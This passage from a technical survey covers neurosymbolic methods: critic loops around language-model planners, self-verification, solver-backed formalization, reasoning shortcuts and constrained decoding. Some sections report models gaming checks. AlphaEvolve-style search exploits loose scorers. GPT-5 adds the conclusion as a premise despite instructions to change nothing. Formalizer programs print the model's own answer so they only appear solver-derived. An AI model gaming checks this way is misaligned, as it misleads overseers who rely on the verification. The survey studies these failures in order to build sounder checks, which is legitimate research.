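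The first travel experiment used Travel Planner, a benchmark in which the model must choose flights, restaurants and rooms that satisfy a budget and other constraints. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) allowed ten rounds on each of 180 requests. GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's from 0% to 5%. GPT-3.5-Turbo's pass rate was 1.1% with only the output format checked, 1.6% with only the hard constraints, and 2.8% with only the common-sense constraints. The common-sense checks counted as style critics, but in practice they could also reject a plan, since the loop ran until every critic accepted it.

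GPT-4-Turbo delivered a plan for every request, but only 20.6% passed, so the harness seems to have returned its last plan even when the critics had rejected it. This doesn't affect the pass rate, but a deployed system would have to return nothing in those cases to keep its guarantee.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that added three tasks from Natural Plan, a benchmark of scheduling problems written in ordinary language. The experiment again allowed ten rounds. The table gives the share of problems solved before and after adding the loop.

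| Task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

These are 2024 models, and newer ones plan much better without help. The comparison also favors the loop, because its critics were the benchmarks' own checking code. The model in the loop got up to ten attempts with feedback from its grader, while the baseline got one attempt without feedback.

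On the hardest trips, through ten cities, the loop raised GPT-4o from 0 to 6 correct plans out of 200 and left GPT-4o mini at 0. The critics worked as well as they did on the shorter trips, but the loop depends heavily on the model, and these models hardly ever wrote a plan the critics could approve.

Even the guarantee covers only what the critics check. The goal of the meeting task is to meet as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible. As Gundawar and colleagues describe it, this critic would accept a feasible plan to meet just one friend.

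Changes to the loop affected scores considerably. When GPT-4o mini wrote several candidates per round, its calendar score rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. On Travel Planner, removing accommodation from later prompts once it had failed a check raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%. Naming only the first fault worked about as well as listing them all, and both worked better than rejecting a candidate without explanation.

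Stechly and colleagues conclude from their tests that feedback matters little, and that most of the gain comes from many guesses and a sound verifier. Their results on graph coloring, where the task is to color the points of a network so that no two connected points match, support this. GPT-4 solved 38% of the problems when told only that its answer was wrong, 37% when told the first error, and 40% when given just the original question up to 15 times. But in Blocksworld, the block-stacking domain, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%.

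### Whether a model can check its own plans

Kambhampati and colleagues argue that language models can't verify plans, and so can't improve them through self-critique. If models could check plans reliably, nobody would have to program the critics. Many researchers expected models to be able to check plans, because checking a solution is often computationally easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a language model retrieves something close to what it has seen and doesn't run a checking algorithm, so the existence of an easy algorithm doesn't help it. They see no reason to expect relevant critiques from a model unless its training included corrections as well as correct answers.

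The evidence from GPT-4 supported them at the time. Stechly and colleagues ran up to 15 rounds on 100 problems of each kind:

| Task | One try | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound verifier, names first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| Blocksworld with obscured names | 4% | 0% | 8% |

As a verifier for graph coloring, GPT-4 was mainly too strict. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings and accepted only 25 of 382 incorrect ones. The loop therefore discarded correct answers and often ended with a worse one when the rounds ran out.

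Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a very different result in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), using models from October 2024. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 49.8% without critique. It scored 85.5% when it criticized its own plans for up to ten rounds, and 89.3% when each verdict was a majority of five critiques. Feedback from VAL raised the score to 91.5%, only 2.2 points higher.

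Much of the difference seems to come from the prompt, which gives the model the rules of the domain and numbered instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them, and write down the resulting state. In effect, the model carries out VAL's procedure in writing. On validation problems with up to seven blocks, this prompt raised the score from about 56% to 79.5%. Without the rules and the numbered steps, the score reached 64%. A general request to verify the plan raised it only to 57.5%.

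When the model critiques its own plans, it still makes mistakes, mostly by accepting bad ones. On the test problems with up to seven blocks, self-critique reached 79.5%, compared with 92.7% for a perfect verifier. Gemma 2, a smaller model, didn't improve on Blocksworld at all. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) claims that prompting alone can beat earlier results that relied on external verifiers.

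Lu and colleagues tested models on nine benchmarks, from Sudoku to general knowledge, and found that they gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. One possible explanation is that newer models already check their work while solving, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

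In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested critics on agents that act one step at a time, where an impossible action ends the attempt. A second copy of the same model reviewed every action before the agent took it. This review didn't improve any of the four models' scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 40% to 35% of the solvable tasks, and GPT-4o mini's from 7.5% to 0%. With only 40 tasks, these drops could be due to chance. Impossible actions ended 66% of the attempts with the critic and 67% without it. With the critic, 15% of attempts ran out of budget because every rejection used up a turn.

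This conflicts with Bohnet and colleagues' result less directly than it may seem. Their critic was given the rules and traced a complete plan from a known starting state, while the agents' critic had only the conversation record and couldn't look up the current state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues also deliberately chose older models without long reasoning, so their result is weak evidence about current models.

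Language models can now verify some plans, at least for small puzzles with clear rules, but none of these experiments shows that a model's approval guarantees a plan is correct. When the rules are available in PDDL, VAL can check a plan against them with very little computation, so there is little reason to give the final decision to a model. In mathematics, the Lean kernel checks proofs just as strictly.

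### AlphaEvolve and the automatic scorer

When a verifier returns a score, the model can improve earlier candidates that scored well. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs in this way. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a scoring function. The harness selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and Gemini models write changes to them. The harness runs each new program, grades it with the scoring function, and adds promising ones to the database. Gestrin and Seipp's evolved planning heuristics came from a similar process.

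The models propose the programs, but the scorer has more control than an ordinary verifier. It determines which program is selected in the end and strongly influences which programs the models are given along the way.

AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can check the method exactly by expanding its formulas. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A simulator of Google's data centers scored the candidate rules, so the scores were only as reliable as the simulation until Google tested the rule directly by putting it to use.

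A loose scorer rewards programs that exploit its gaps. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the scorer checks its value at a thousand points. A program can gain a better score with a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, who applied AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems in 2025, reported loopholes of this kind and had to design their scorers to close them. Such exploits can arise without the models intending to deceive, because the search keeps whatever scores well and builds on it.

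Ordinary software tests have similar gaps. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's original tests, then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on that program. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

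Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Some of these models could not match a single try by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. The share of accepted programs that were wrong also rose with the number of tries, as the easy tasks dropped out.

Whether to keep trying depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, an accepted program is worth using only if it is more than 80% likely to be correct. In the earlier arithmetic, the 84% case barely meets this standard and the 33% case falls far short. Stroebl and colleagues found that at this four-to-one ratio, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing were free, and that at high enough ratios it was zero.

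### Tasks without a sound verifier

Most requests have no complete formal test. A program can check that a travel plan stays within budget, but not that the traveler will enjoy it. For a mathematics question with an unknown answer, the harness can't identify which of a hundred attempts is right.

A common substitute for a verifier is to return the answer that the model gives most often. This works if the wrong answers are scattered, even when fewer than half of the attempts are correct. If one wrong answer is the most common, however, more attempts make the vote more certain to choose it. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition problems. At least one attempt was correct on 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only 45%. The vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts. A sound verifier could have raised accuracy by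 up to 43 percentage points without any change to the model.

A model from another family can act as the verifier, and Lu and colleagues give some reason to prefer this to having a model check its own output. The verifier's errors still limit how accurate the accepted candidates are. Sound critics can also check the parts of a task that have formal rules, and guarantee those parts. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this to space-mission planning, where each specialist can only certify that they have no objection to the plan.

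Language models can also help write the critics. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write several of the Travel Planner critics, which matched the benchmark's versions after small corrections. But they had the benchmark's own code to compare against. On a new task, someone has to read a generated critic carefully before relying on it to reject candidates.

A person can also judge the finished plan, but model-written plans often look reasonable to non-experts and then fail in practice. Kambhampati and colleagues keep people out of the repeated prompting, partly because it takes too much of their time and because a person who knows the answer may unwittingly steer the model toward it. They ask experts to correct the rules once per domain and users to fill in missing requirements once per problem.

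## The neural part supplies facts or formulas and a solver derives the answer

In the LLM-Modulo loop, the model writes a plan and sound critics reject it if it breaks a rule. A model used as a formalizer instead translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver finds the answer. The solver can search far more options than a model can write out, and a complete solver can also establish that a problem has no solution. But the basic pipeline doesn't check whether the translation matches the original problem.

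### Four systems from 2023

Four systems from 2023 made this design popular. In LLM+P, a person describes the available actions in PDDL, and the language model translates the task into PDDL, such as where the blocks are and where they should go. An ordinary planner finds the plan, and the model puts it into words. In SatLM, the model writes constraints for Z3, a solver that handles both logic and arithmetic.

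*Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how LINC and Logic-LM, two systems that answer logic questions, differ. LINC translates the same question several times and takes a majority vote over the solver's answers. Logic-LM translates the question once, and if the solver can't run the translation, the harness sends the error message back to the model for repair. Logic-LM works with several solvers, but someone has to specify in advance which kind of reasoning a task needs.

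### A puzzle translated correctly and incorrectly

Take a puzzle of three sentences: "Only people with a badge can enter the lab. Ana has a badge. Ben does not." Can Ana enter the lab? The puzzle leaves this open, because a badge is necessary but may not be enough. Ana might also need safety training. A correct translation is:

```
for every x: CanEnter(x) → HasBadge(x)
HasBadge(Ana)
not HasBadge(Ben)
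```

The solver tries to prove `CanEnter(Ana)` and then `not CanEnter(Ana)`. It can prove neither, because the three lines are consistent with either one, so it returns "uncertain". If the question is about Ben, the solver returns "no", because anyone who can enter has a badge and Ben has none.

Now suppose the model misreads "only" and writes the first line backwards:

```
for every x: HasBadge(x) → CanEnter(x)
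```

The solver now proves `CanEnter(Ana)` in one step and returns "yes". For Ben it returns "uncertain", although the correct answer is "no". Both answers are wrong, but the solver made no mistake, because each follows from the formula it received.

The solver derives its answer from the formula, so the model that writes the formula determines which problem gets solved. In the LLM-Modulo loop, a bad plan usually wastes only one round. Here, the solver does not catch a bad translation, and the valid proof behind the answer makes it look more trustworthy than a guess. The same can happen when a model translates a company's written policy into rules for a gate.

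### Formulas that don't run and formulas that mean something else

Some formulas don't run, for instance because a bracket is missing or they call a function the solver doesn't have. Others run but have the wrong meaning, like the reversed badge rule. Ni and colleagues measure the two problems separately, counting how often a system produces a formula that runs and how often the answer is correct when it does.

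Logic-LM's repair step helps only with formulas that don't run. The reversed badge rule runs without an error, so the harness has no error message to send back to the model.

If the repairs also fail, the system can abstain or fall back on the model's own reasoning in words. On AR-LSAT, a set of logic questions from the American law school admission test, Logic-LM with GPT-4 answers 20% of the questions correctly if it abstains in these cases and 43% if it falls back. With the fallback, more than half of its correct answers therefore seem to come from the model alone, with no guarantee from the solver. A user can't tell these answers from the solver's unless the harness labels them.

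A formula can differ in meaning from the text it translates in many ways. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) lists mistranslated sentences, such as "some" for "every" or a reversed condition, and premises that the model invents or leaves out. A model can also write premises that contradict each other, which is especially dangerous because in standard logic any conclusion follows from a contradiction.

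### Tests of whether models game the translation

A model that writes both the premises and the proof could cheat by choosing premises that make the proof easy. Lean would accept the result, because its kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the premises as written. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems in English. They count an unfaithful translation as gaming if it allows a proof that a faithful one would not, regardless of intent.

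In the first experiment, the models wrote the premises, conclusion and proof together. When they could choose their answer, they answered "uncertain" on 27–43% of the problems, and 94–98% of their definite answers were correct. Kim and colleagues then told the models to prove a particular answer or report failure. When that answer was wrong, they mostly reported failure.

Claude Opus 4.5 classified 124 wrong answers from this experiment and judged that 95 of them came from faithful translations. Some of the problems had contradictory premises or a wrong answer key. Adding a hint that a literal translation might not be enough raised the share of unfaithful translations among the wrong answers from 16% to 35%, but those shares represent only 12 and 17 cases.

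In the second experiment, the model first wrote the premises and the conclusion, then received them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 still added a premise in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the judge model classified, the new premise was the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added a premise in some runs but not others, the runs with an added premise took an average of 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without one. GPT-5 therefore probably added premises after failing to find a proof without them.

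DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises in the second step, but it sometimes mistranslated them in the first. One problem gives the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It wrote in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 translated Tokyo and the last summer Olympics separately and failed to connect them. It then added the conclusion as a premise and answered "uncertain" despite having a proof.

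A harness can catch GPT-5's additions by comparing the premises before and after the second step, which is how Kim and colleagues found them. It could also reject any proof that comes with changed premises, which would enforce an instruction that GPT-5 sometimes didn't follow. This comparison can't catch DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, because the translation can only be checked against the English sentence, and the judge model missed the error too. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the first experiment, but some unfaithful translations may have escaped their checks.

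### FaithformBench and silent correction

A translation can also be wrong because it repairs a mistake. A program might check a mathematical solution by translating each step into Lean and trying to prove it. If a step says 2 × 54 = 118 but the translator writes 2 × 54 = 108, Lean proves the corrected statement and the program approves the faulty step. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction in *FaithformBench*, and this example comes from StepFun, a specialized translator.

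Cornish and colleagues started with 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free. GPT-5.2 changed a number, a sign or a condition in each step to make it false. Three judge models found that, on average, 97.8% of the altered steps were false. Each translator then turned the original and altered steps into Lean, and a separate proving model tried to prove and to refute every translation. If the prover proves the translation of a false step, the translator has almost certainly changed the step's meaning.

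The method needs no human-written translations to compare with, but it finds only some of the errors. It can't detect a translation that is false for a different reason than the original step, and it doesn't count a translation error when the prover fails. The measured error rates are therefore lower bounds.

Four of the eight translators were small models trained specifically for this task, and the other four were general-purpose models. All four specialized models often corrected errors silently. Goedel, the one that turned the fewest correct steps into false statements, also made the most silent corrections, particularly on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training the models to produce statements that Lean can prove.

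The general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections, perhaps partly because their prompt included an instruction not to fix mistakes and worked examples of false statements translated faithfully. They still failed in some cases. In one false step, the change equals the amount paid plus the total cost. Claude Opus 4.7 made this equation both a premise and the conclusion, so the proof was a single line. GPT-5.2 reduced a false claim that a line segment is 12 units long to 12 = 12.

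Some of the failures are hard to spot even for someone who reads Lean. In one problem, 3^x = 5 for a real number *x*, so 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. The altered step gives 51. A translator called Kimina declared *x* a natural number, which is the only visible error. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the premise is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including the false one.

### Formalizers that solve the problem first

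A formalizer is supposed to leave the solving to the solver. Many formalizers are now reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before their output. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined this reasoning in 2,000 attempts by three open-weight models at scheduling tasks, logic grid puzzles and block-stacking problems. The models wrote either constraints for a solver or an ordinary Python program that had to do its own searching.

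In 85% of the attempts, the model tried out values for the unknowns before writing the program, often until it had a complete answer. These trials used 24% of all the reasoning tokens. On meeting planning, they grew from about 3,900 tokens per attempt for the smallest third of the problems to about 11,000 for the largest third, where handing the search to a solver should save the most.

Most of this work was wasted, because the program usually computed the answer again. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran used something from the model's own answer. Of these, 47 printed an answer they hadn't computed, 88 fixed part of the solution in advance, and 28 searched in an order that led to the model's answer.

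Testing a program's output cannot show whether the program derived the answer or only printed the model's. All 26 programs that printed a correct model answer passed, and all 19 that printed a wrong one failed. Programs that ran their own search were correct in 32% of the 84 cases where the model's answer was wrong. In 37 of those cases, though, the program gave the same wrong answer as the model, perhaps because both relied on the same misreading of the problem.

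When a program only prints an answer, that answer comes from the model rather than the solver. The pipeline looks the same from outside, but the answer is no better supported than if the model had given it directly.

Models did more of the solving themselves when writing Python than when writing Z3. On meeting planning, solving took up 38% of the reasoning text on average for Python and about 18% for Z3. In Python the model has to design the search, while in Z3 it only has to state the constraints.

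Amonkar and colleagues tried several remedies. Warning the model not to solve the problem reduced the solving by about a quarter. Asking for programs for five problems at once reduced it by 62% per problem, but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The most effective remedy hid the values by replacing every name, time and place in the prompt with a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T1`. The program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving without lowering accuracy.

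With placeholders, the model can't print a finished answer because it never receives the data. In the procurement experiment described earlier, a gate similarly worked better than an instruction. Of the two models tested with placeholders, GPT-OSS wrote 31% less reasoning and Qwen wrote 54% more, partly to make its programs handle values it wasn't given. Placeholders also work only when a problem's values can be separated cleanly from its structure, and Amonkar and colleagues used them only for calendar and meeting problems.

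### Translating back and comparing

None of these remedies checks whether the formula matches the original text. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, test a check that needs no reference translation:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
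3. The model translates that English into a second formula.
4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are logically equivalent.
5. If they aren't, a model judges which translation went wrong first. The harness has that step repaired, repeats the later steps and checks again, up to three times.

They applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. For the traffic rules, Claude Opus 4.6 produced equivalent formulas 45% of the time without repairs and 85% with them. GPT-5.2 reached 91% when Claude diagnosed where the errors were. When GPT-5.2 did this itself, it attributed the errors to the first translation in 83% of the repair rounds, and redoing everything worked slightly better than its targeted repairs.

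These percentages measure agreement between two formulas, not accuracy. If the model reverses the badge rule in step 1, an accurate back-translation reads "Everyone with a badge can enter the lab." An accurate second translation then reproduces the reversed formula, and the check passes. Whenever steps 2 and 3 are accurate, the formulas match, even if the first one is wrong. Repairing step 2 or 3 can also raise the agreement without changing the first formula.

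The check is still useful, probably because rules that are hard to translate tend to cause errors at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model marked the pair as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the formulas disagreed as when they agreed. But it also marked about 16% of the pairs whose formulas agreed. The model's judgments are noisy, so the 16% isn't an exact error rate, but equivalent formulas alone are not enough to accept a translation.

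Across both sets of rules and both models, no method could repair 26 rules. Some needed a concept that the formal vocabulary lacked. Others had nested conditions or an exception that the back-translation turned into a positive statement. The failed check identifies these rules, which lawyers would presumably want someone to review by hand.

### Discarding drafts that can't be right

Ni and colleagues use the solver to filter translations. Their system, Draft-and-Prune, has the model write several plain-language plans for formalizing a question, then write a program from each. The solver runs all the programs. If a multiple-choice question has exactly one correct option, a program that allows none or several must be wrong, so the system discards it. It then chooses the final answer by a vote over the remaining programs' results.

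On AR-LSAT with GPT-4, this raised accuracy, measured without a fallback, to 78%. LINC, which also uses voting, scored 38%, and the best earlier system in the comparison scored 53%. The filter can catch contradictory premises, since they leave no possible options, and missing constraints, since they may leave too many possible options.

The filter can't catch a wrong formula that allows exactly one answer. The reversed badge rule gives a definite "yes" for Ana, so it would survive. Correct drafts could outvote it, but only if they outnumber the drafts that make the same mistake. The filter also depends on knowing how many correct answers there should be. That number is known for exam questions, but a question about a contract or a statute may have no settled answer.

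### Letting the model choose the solver

Choosing a solver is part of stating the problem, because solvers can treat the same facts differently. In the badge puzzle, a first-order logic solver returns "uncertain" for Ana, but Datalog would return "no" because it counts anything it can't derive as false.

In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (Xu, Beckmann and colleagues, 2025), a model chooses the solver for each problem. It splits the input into separate questions if necessary and labels each one by the kind of reasoning it needs. The harness passes each question to one of four solvers, and the model translates the question into that solver's language. The test set mixed five kinds of problem, from logic puzzles to matching patients with clinical trials.

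Both models almost always chose the expected solver, GPT-4o for 98.0% of the problems and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 99.3%. But GPT-4o answered 92% of the problems correctly and DeepSeek-V3.1 only 73%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the quality of the translations.

This is even clearer in smaller models. A 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 chose the right solver 98% of the time but answered only 13% of the problems correctly. Training it on GPT-4o's translations raised the share of correct answers to 50%. Letting a model choose the solver therefore means that a person doesn't have to choose it in advance, but it doesn't make the formulas more faithful.

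### Learned perception and fixed rules

In the systems described so far, a language model writes the formulas. In an older kind of hybrid, a person writes the rules and a network supplies only the facts, usually from images. In the standard example, digit addition, a network estimates which digit each of two handwritten images shows, and a fixed rule adds them. The training data gives only the sum for each pair of images.

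The rule also helps train the network. If *p* and *q* are the network's probabilities for the left and right digits, the probability of a sum of 3 is

```
P(sum = 3) = p(0)q(3) + p(1)q(2) + p(2)q(1) + p(3)q(0)
```

Suppose the network classifies the right digit as a 2 with near certainty but gives the left one a probability of 0.5 of being a 1 and 0.5 of being a 7. If the training data gives the sum as 3, only the 1 fits. Training raises the probability of the correct sum, which pushes the network toward classifying the left image as a 1. The network can learn to recognize digits this way without labels for individual digits.

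### Reasoning shortcuts

The sums don't always contain enough information. A network can learn the wrong meaning for its symbols and still satisfy every rule, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example with the digits 0 to 3. The training data pairs 0 only with 3, and 1 only with 2, so every sum is 3. The network must read each digit as a different number. Eight readings satisfy all the sums:

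| Image of 0 | Image of 1 | Image of 2 | Image of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Only the first row is correct. A network that has learned the second row reads every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1, but it still gets every sum in the training data right. If it later has to add 1 and 1, it answers 4, even though the addition rule is correct.

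Labeling individual digits can remove the shortcuts, depending on which digits are labeled. Labeling the images of 1 leaves only the first and third rows. (Takemura and colleagues say that four readings remain, which is true only if two digits may share a reading.) Labeling the images of 2 as well doesn't help, because both rows already have 2 right. Labeling the images of 0 or 3 leaves only the correct row.

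More varied sums can also rule out wrong readings without labels. Including 0 + 0 = 0 in the training data forces the network to read 0 correctly, which leaves only the first two rows. Including 0 + 1 = 1 as well rules out the second. If the data includes every pair of digits, no fixed relabeling gives the correct sums, because each digit also appears paired with itself.

Even then, other shortcuts can remain. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, point out that a network might swap the symbols for the left and right digits. The order doesn't affect the sum, so the training data can't correct this, but labels for the digits on one side would.

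The other example is a car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. The network may report both as a red light. The car still stops when it should, so its decisions don't reveal the error. But suppose a new rule lets the car ignore a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. If the network then reports a pedestrian as a red light during an emergency, the rules let the car drive on.

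High accuracy on the training task can't rule out a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues instead use a solver to list every reading of the symbols that satisfies the rules. If there is more than one, their program adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. This works when there are few enough symbols and rules, but the general problem is computationally hard. Checking only whether two symbols can swap meanings isn't enough, because three or more may be able to exchange meanings in a cycle.

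Marconato and colleagues describe concept labels as the main protection, but these are expensive and so usually unavailable. Alternatives include training on several tasks at once and changing the rules so that fewer interpretations of the concepts fit. For the car, a second task that requires different actions for pedestrians and red lights would force the network to distinguish them, provided the training data includes enough cases of each.

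### When a model also writes the rules

A language model can also write the rules for a perception system. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a model a description in English and a list of the available variables. The model might then write a rule that if the light is green and the road is clear, the car moves forward. The system gives zero probability to any output that breaks the rule.

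The best models often wrote formulas close to those of human experts, though the results depended on how detailed the description was. Errors in formulas that ran sometimes had little effect on the final predictions. The list of variables made the task easier, since the models didn't have to decide which concepts to include in the rules.

The network may still avoid invalid outputs that an overly permissive formula allows, but it can't choose correct outputs that an overly strict formula rules out, no matter how clearly the image supports them.

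## Rules that remove options before the neural network chooses

A rule can also remove options before the network chooses. In the refund example, the harness could compute the 30 hours first and leave the refund call off the language model's list of actions, instead of blocking the call afterwards with a gate. The model would still run the conversation, but it could not request the refund.

Such a mask divides control over each step. Symbolic code works out which options the rules allow, and the network chooses among them.

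### Masking the next token

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser follows the text written so far and determines which tokens a grammar allows next. The grammar might describe JSON, a common data format, or SQL, the standard database language. The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

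```
q(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) / Z    if the grammar allows t after the prefix
q(t | prefix) = 0                    otherwise
```

Here *p* is the model's own probability, and *Z* is the total probability it gives to the allowed tokens. The grammar allows a token if at least one complete valid output begins with the prefix followed by that token.

Suppose the output must be `{"refund": true}` or `{"refund": false}`, and the model has written everything up to the colon. It gives "false" a probability of 0.3 and "true" 0.1, and spreads the other 0.6 over tokens such as "maybe". *Z* is then 0.4, so the masked probabilities are 0.75 for "false" and 0.25 for "true".

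Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any finished output obeys the grammar. The mask blocks any token that would make a valid ending impossible, and it lets the model stop only when the text is complete.

But the model may never finish its output. If a grammar allows nested brackets, the model can keep opening them until it reaches the length limit. In *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, answered school mathematics problems in JSON. About 12% of the masked outputs still failed to parse, probably because they hit the limit.

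An output can fit the grammar and still be false, as `{"refund": true}` is when the airline owes nothing. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, study programs that refer to things that don't exist, such as an undeclared variable. In one of their tests, the grammar accepted any name as a database column, and all 90 queries referred to a column that the database didn't have.

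The remedy is to rebuild the mask as the program grows. When the model declares a variable, its name is added to the list that later lines may use. For SQL, the list comes from the database's actual columns. This raised the share of queries with the right result from 76% to 100%, while generation ran 11–18% slower than with an ordinary grammar mask. The mask guarantees only that each column exists, so the model still has to choose the right one.

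### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking also changes how often each valid output appears. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grammar that accepts either 00000 or a 1 followed by any four bits, which makes 17 valid strings. If the model is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 for each bit, each of the 32 possible five-bit strings has a probability of 1/32. When only the valid strings are considered, each should have a probability of 1/17.

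Step-by-step masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. Both 0 and 1 are valid first bits, so the mask changes nothing at the first step, and the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask allows only zeros. The other 16 strings each have a probability of 1/32.

To get 1/17, the system would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unmasked model would then complete a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a 0, because the model has to write four more zeros, and 100% after a 1, because any continuation is valid.

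```
first bit 0:   1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32
first bit 1:   1/2 × 1    = 16/32
```

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 1/17 and 16/17. An ordinary mask checks only whether a valid completion exists, not how likely the model is to write it.

The distortion depends on the model as well as the grammar. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "b" 40% of the time. It then completes a valid output only 1% of the time, compared with 10% after "a". Masking therefore produces "ba" 40% of the time, while the correct share is about 6%.

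The completion probability can rarely be calculated exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences for the next ten tokens. The simplest alternative is to let the model write without a mask and discard every invalid output. This produces valid outputs in the right proportions, but it is very slow if the model rarely writes a valid output.

Özgü and colleagues describe several faster approaches. A method called ASAp records the dead ends it reaches and makes them less likely in later samples. Sequential Monte Carlo methods extend several partial outputs in parallel and reweight them along the way. Other systems pair the language model with a much simpler statistical model, for which a program can compute the completion probability exactly.

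The paper's own method, SHIM, learns in advance to estimate the probability that the finished output will be valid. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask. A small statistical model learns from these outputs to make this estimate using the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies each allowed token's probability by the estimate. A bad estimate can distort the proportions further, but the mask still blocks invalid tokens.

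On 14 grammars for short logical formulas, the average distance from the correct distribution, by a standard measure, was 0.16 for masking alone and 0.04 for SHIM. ASAp averaged 0.35, but it is designed to improve with more samples, and Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 per grammar because it required so much computation. SHIM took 2.5 seconds per output, masking alone took 3.0 and ASAp took 16.6. SHIM came closer to the correct distribution than masking alone on three of four database queries and did worse on the fourth.

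Even a perfect correction only restores the model's own relative probabilities for the valid outputs, and these may favor a bad output. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the model's most likely words are "great" and "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The model picks "real", the most likely allowed word, and ends up with "real disaster" when the right output was "major success".

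The model is trained to work under the mask, which blocks disallowed tokens. It receives two rewards, one for outputs to which the original, unmasked model assigns a high probability and one for outputs from which that model can reconstruct the input. On three tasks, including translation into written sign-language symbols, training with both rewards raised scores by an average of 9.8 points over always choosing the most likely allowed token. Training with either reward alone sometimes made the model worse than no training.

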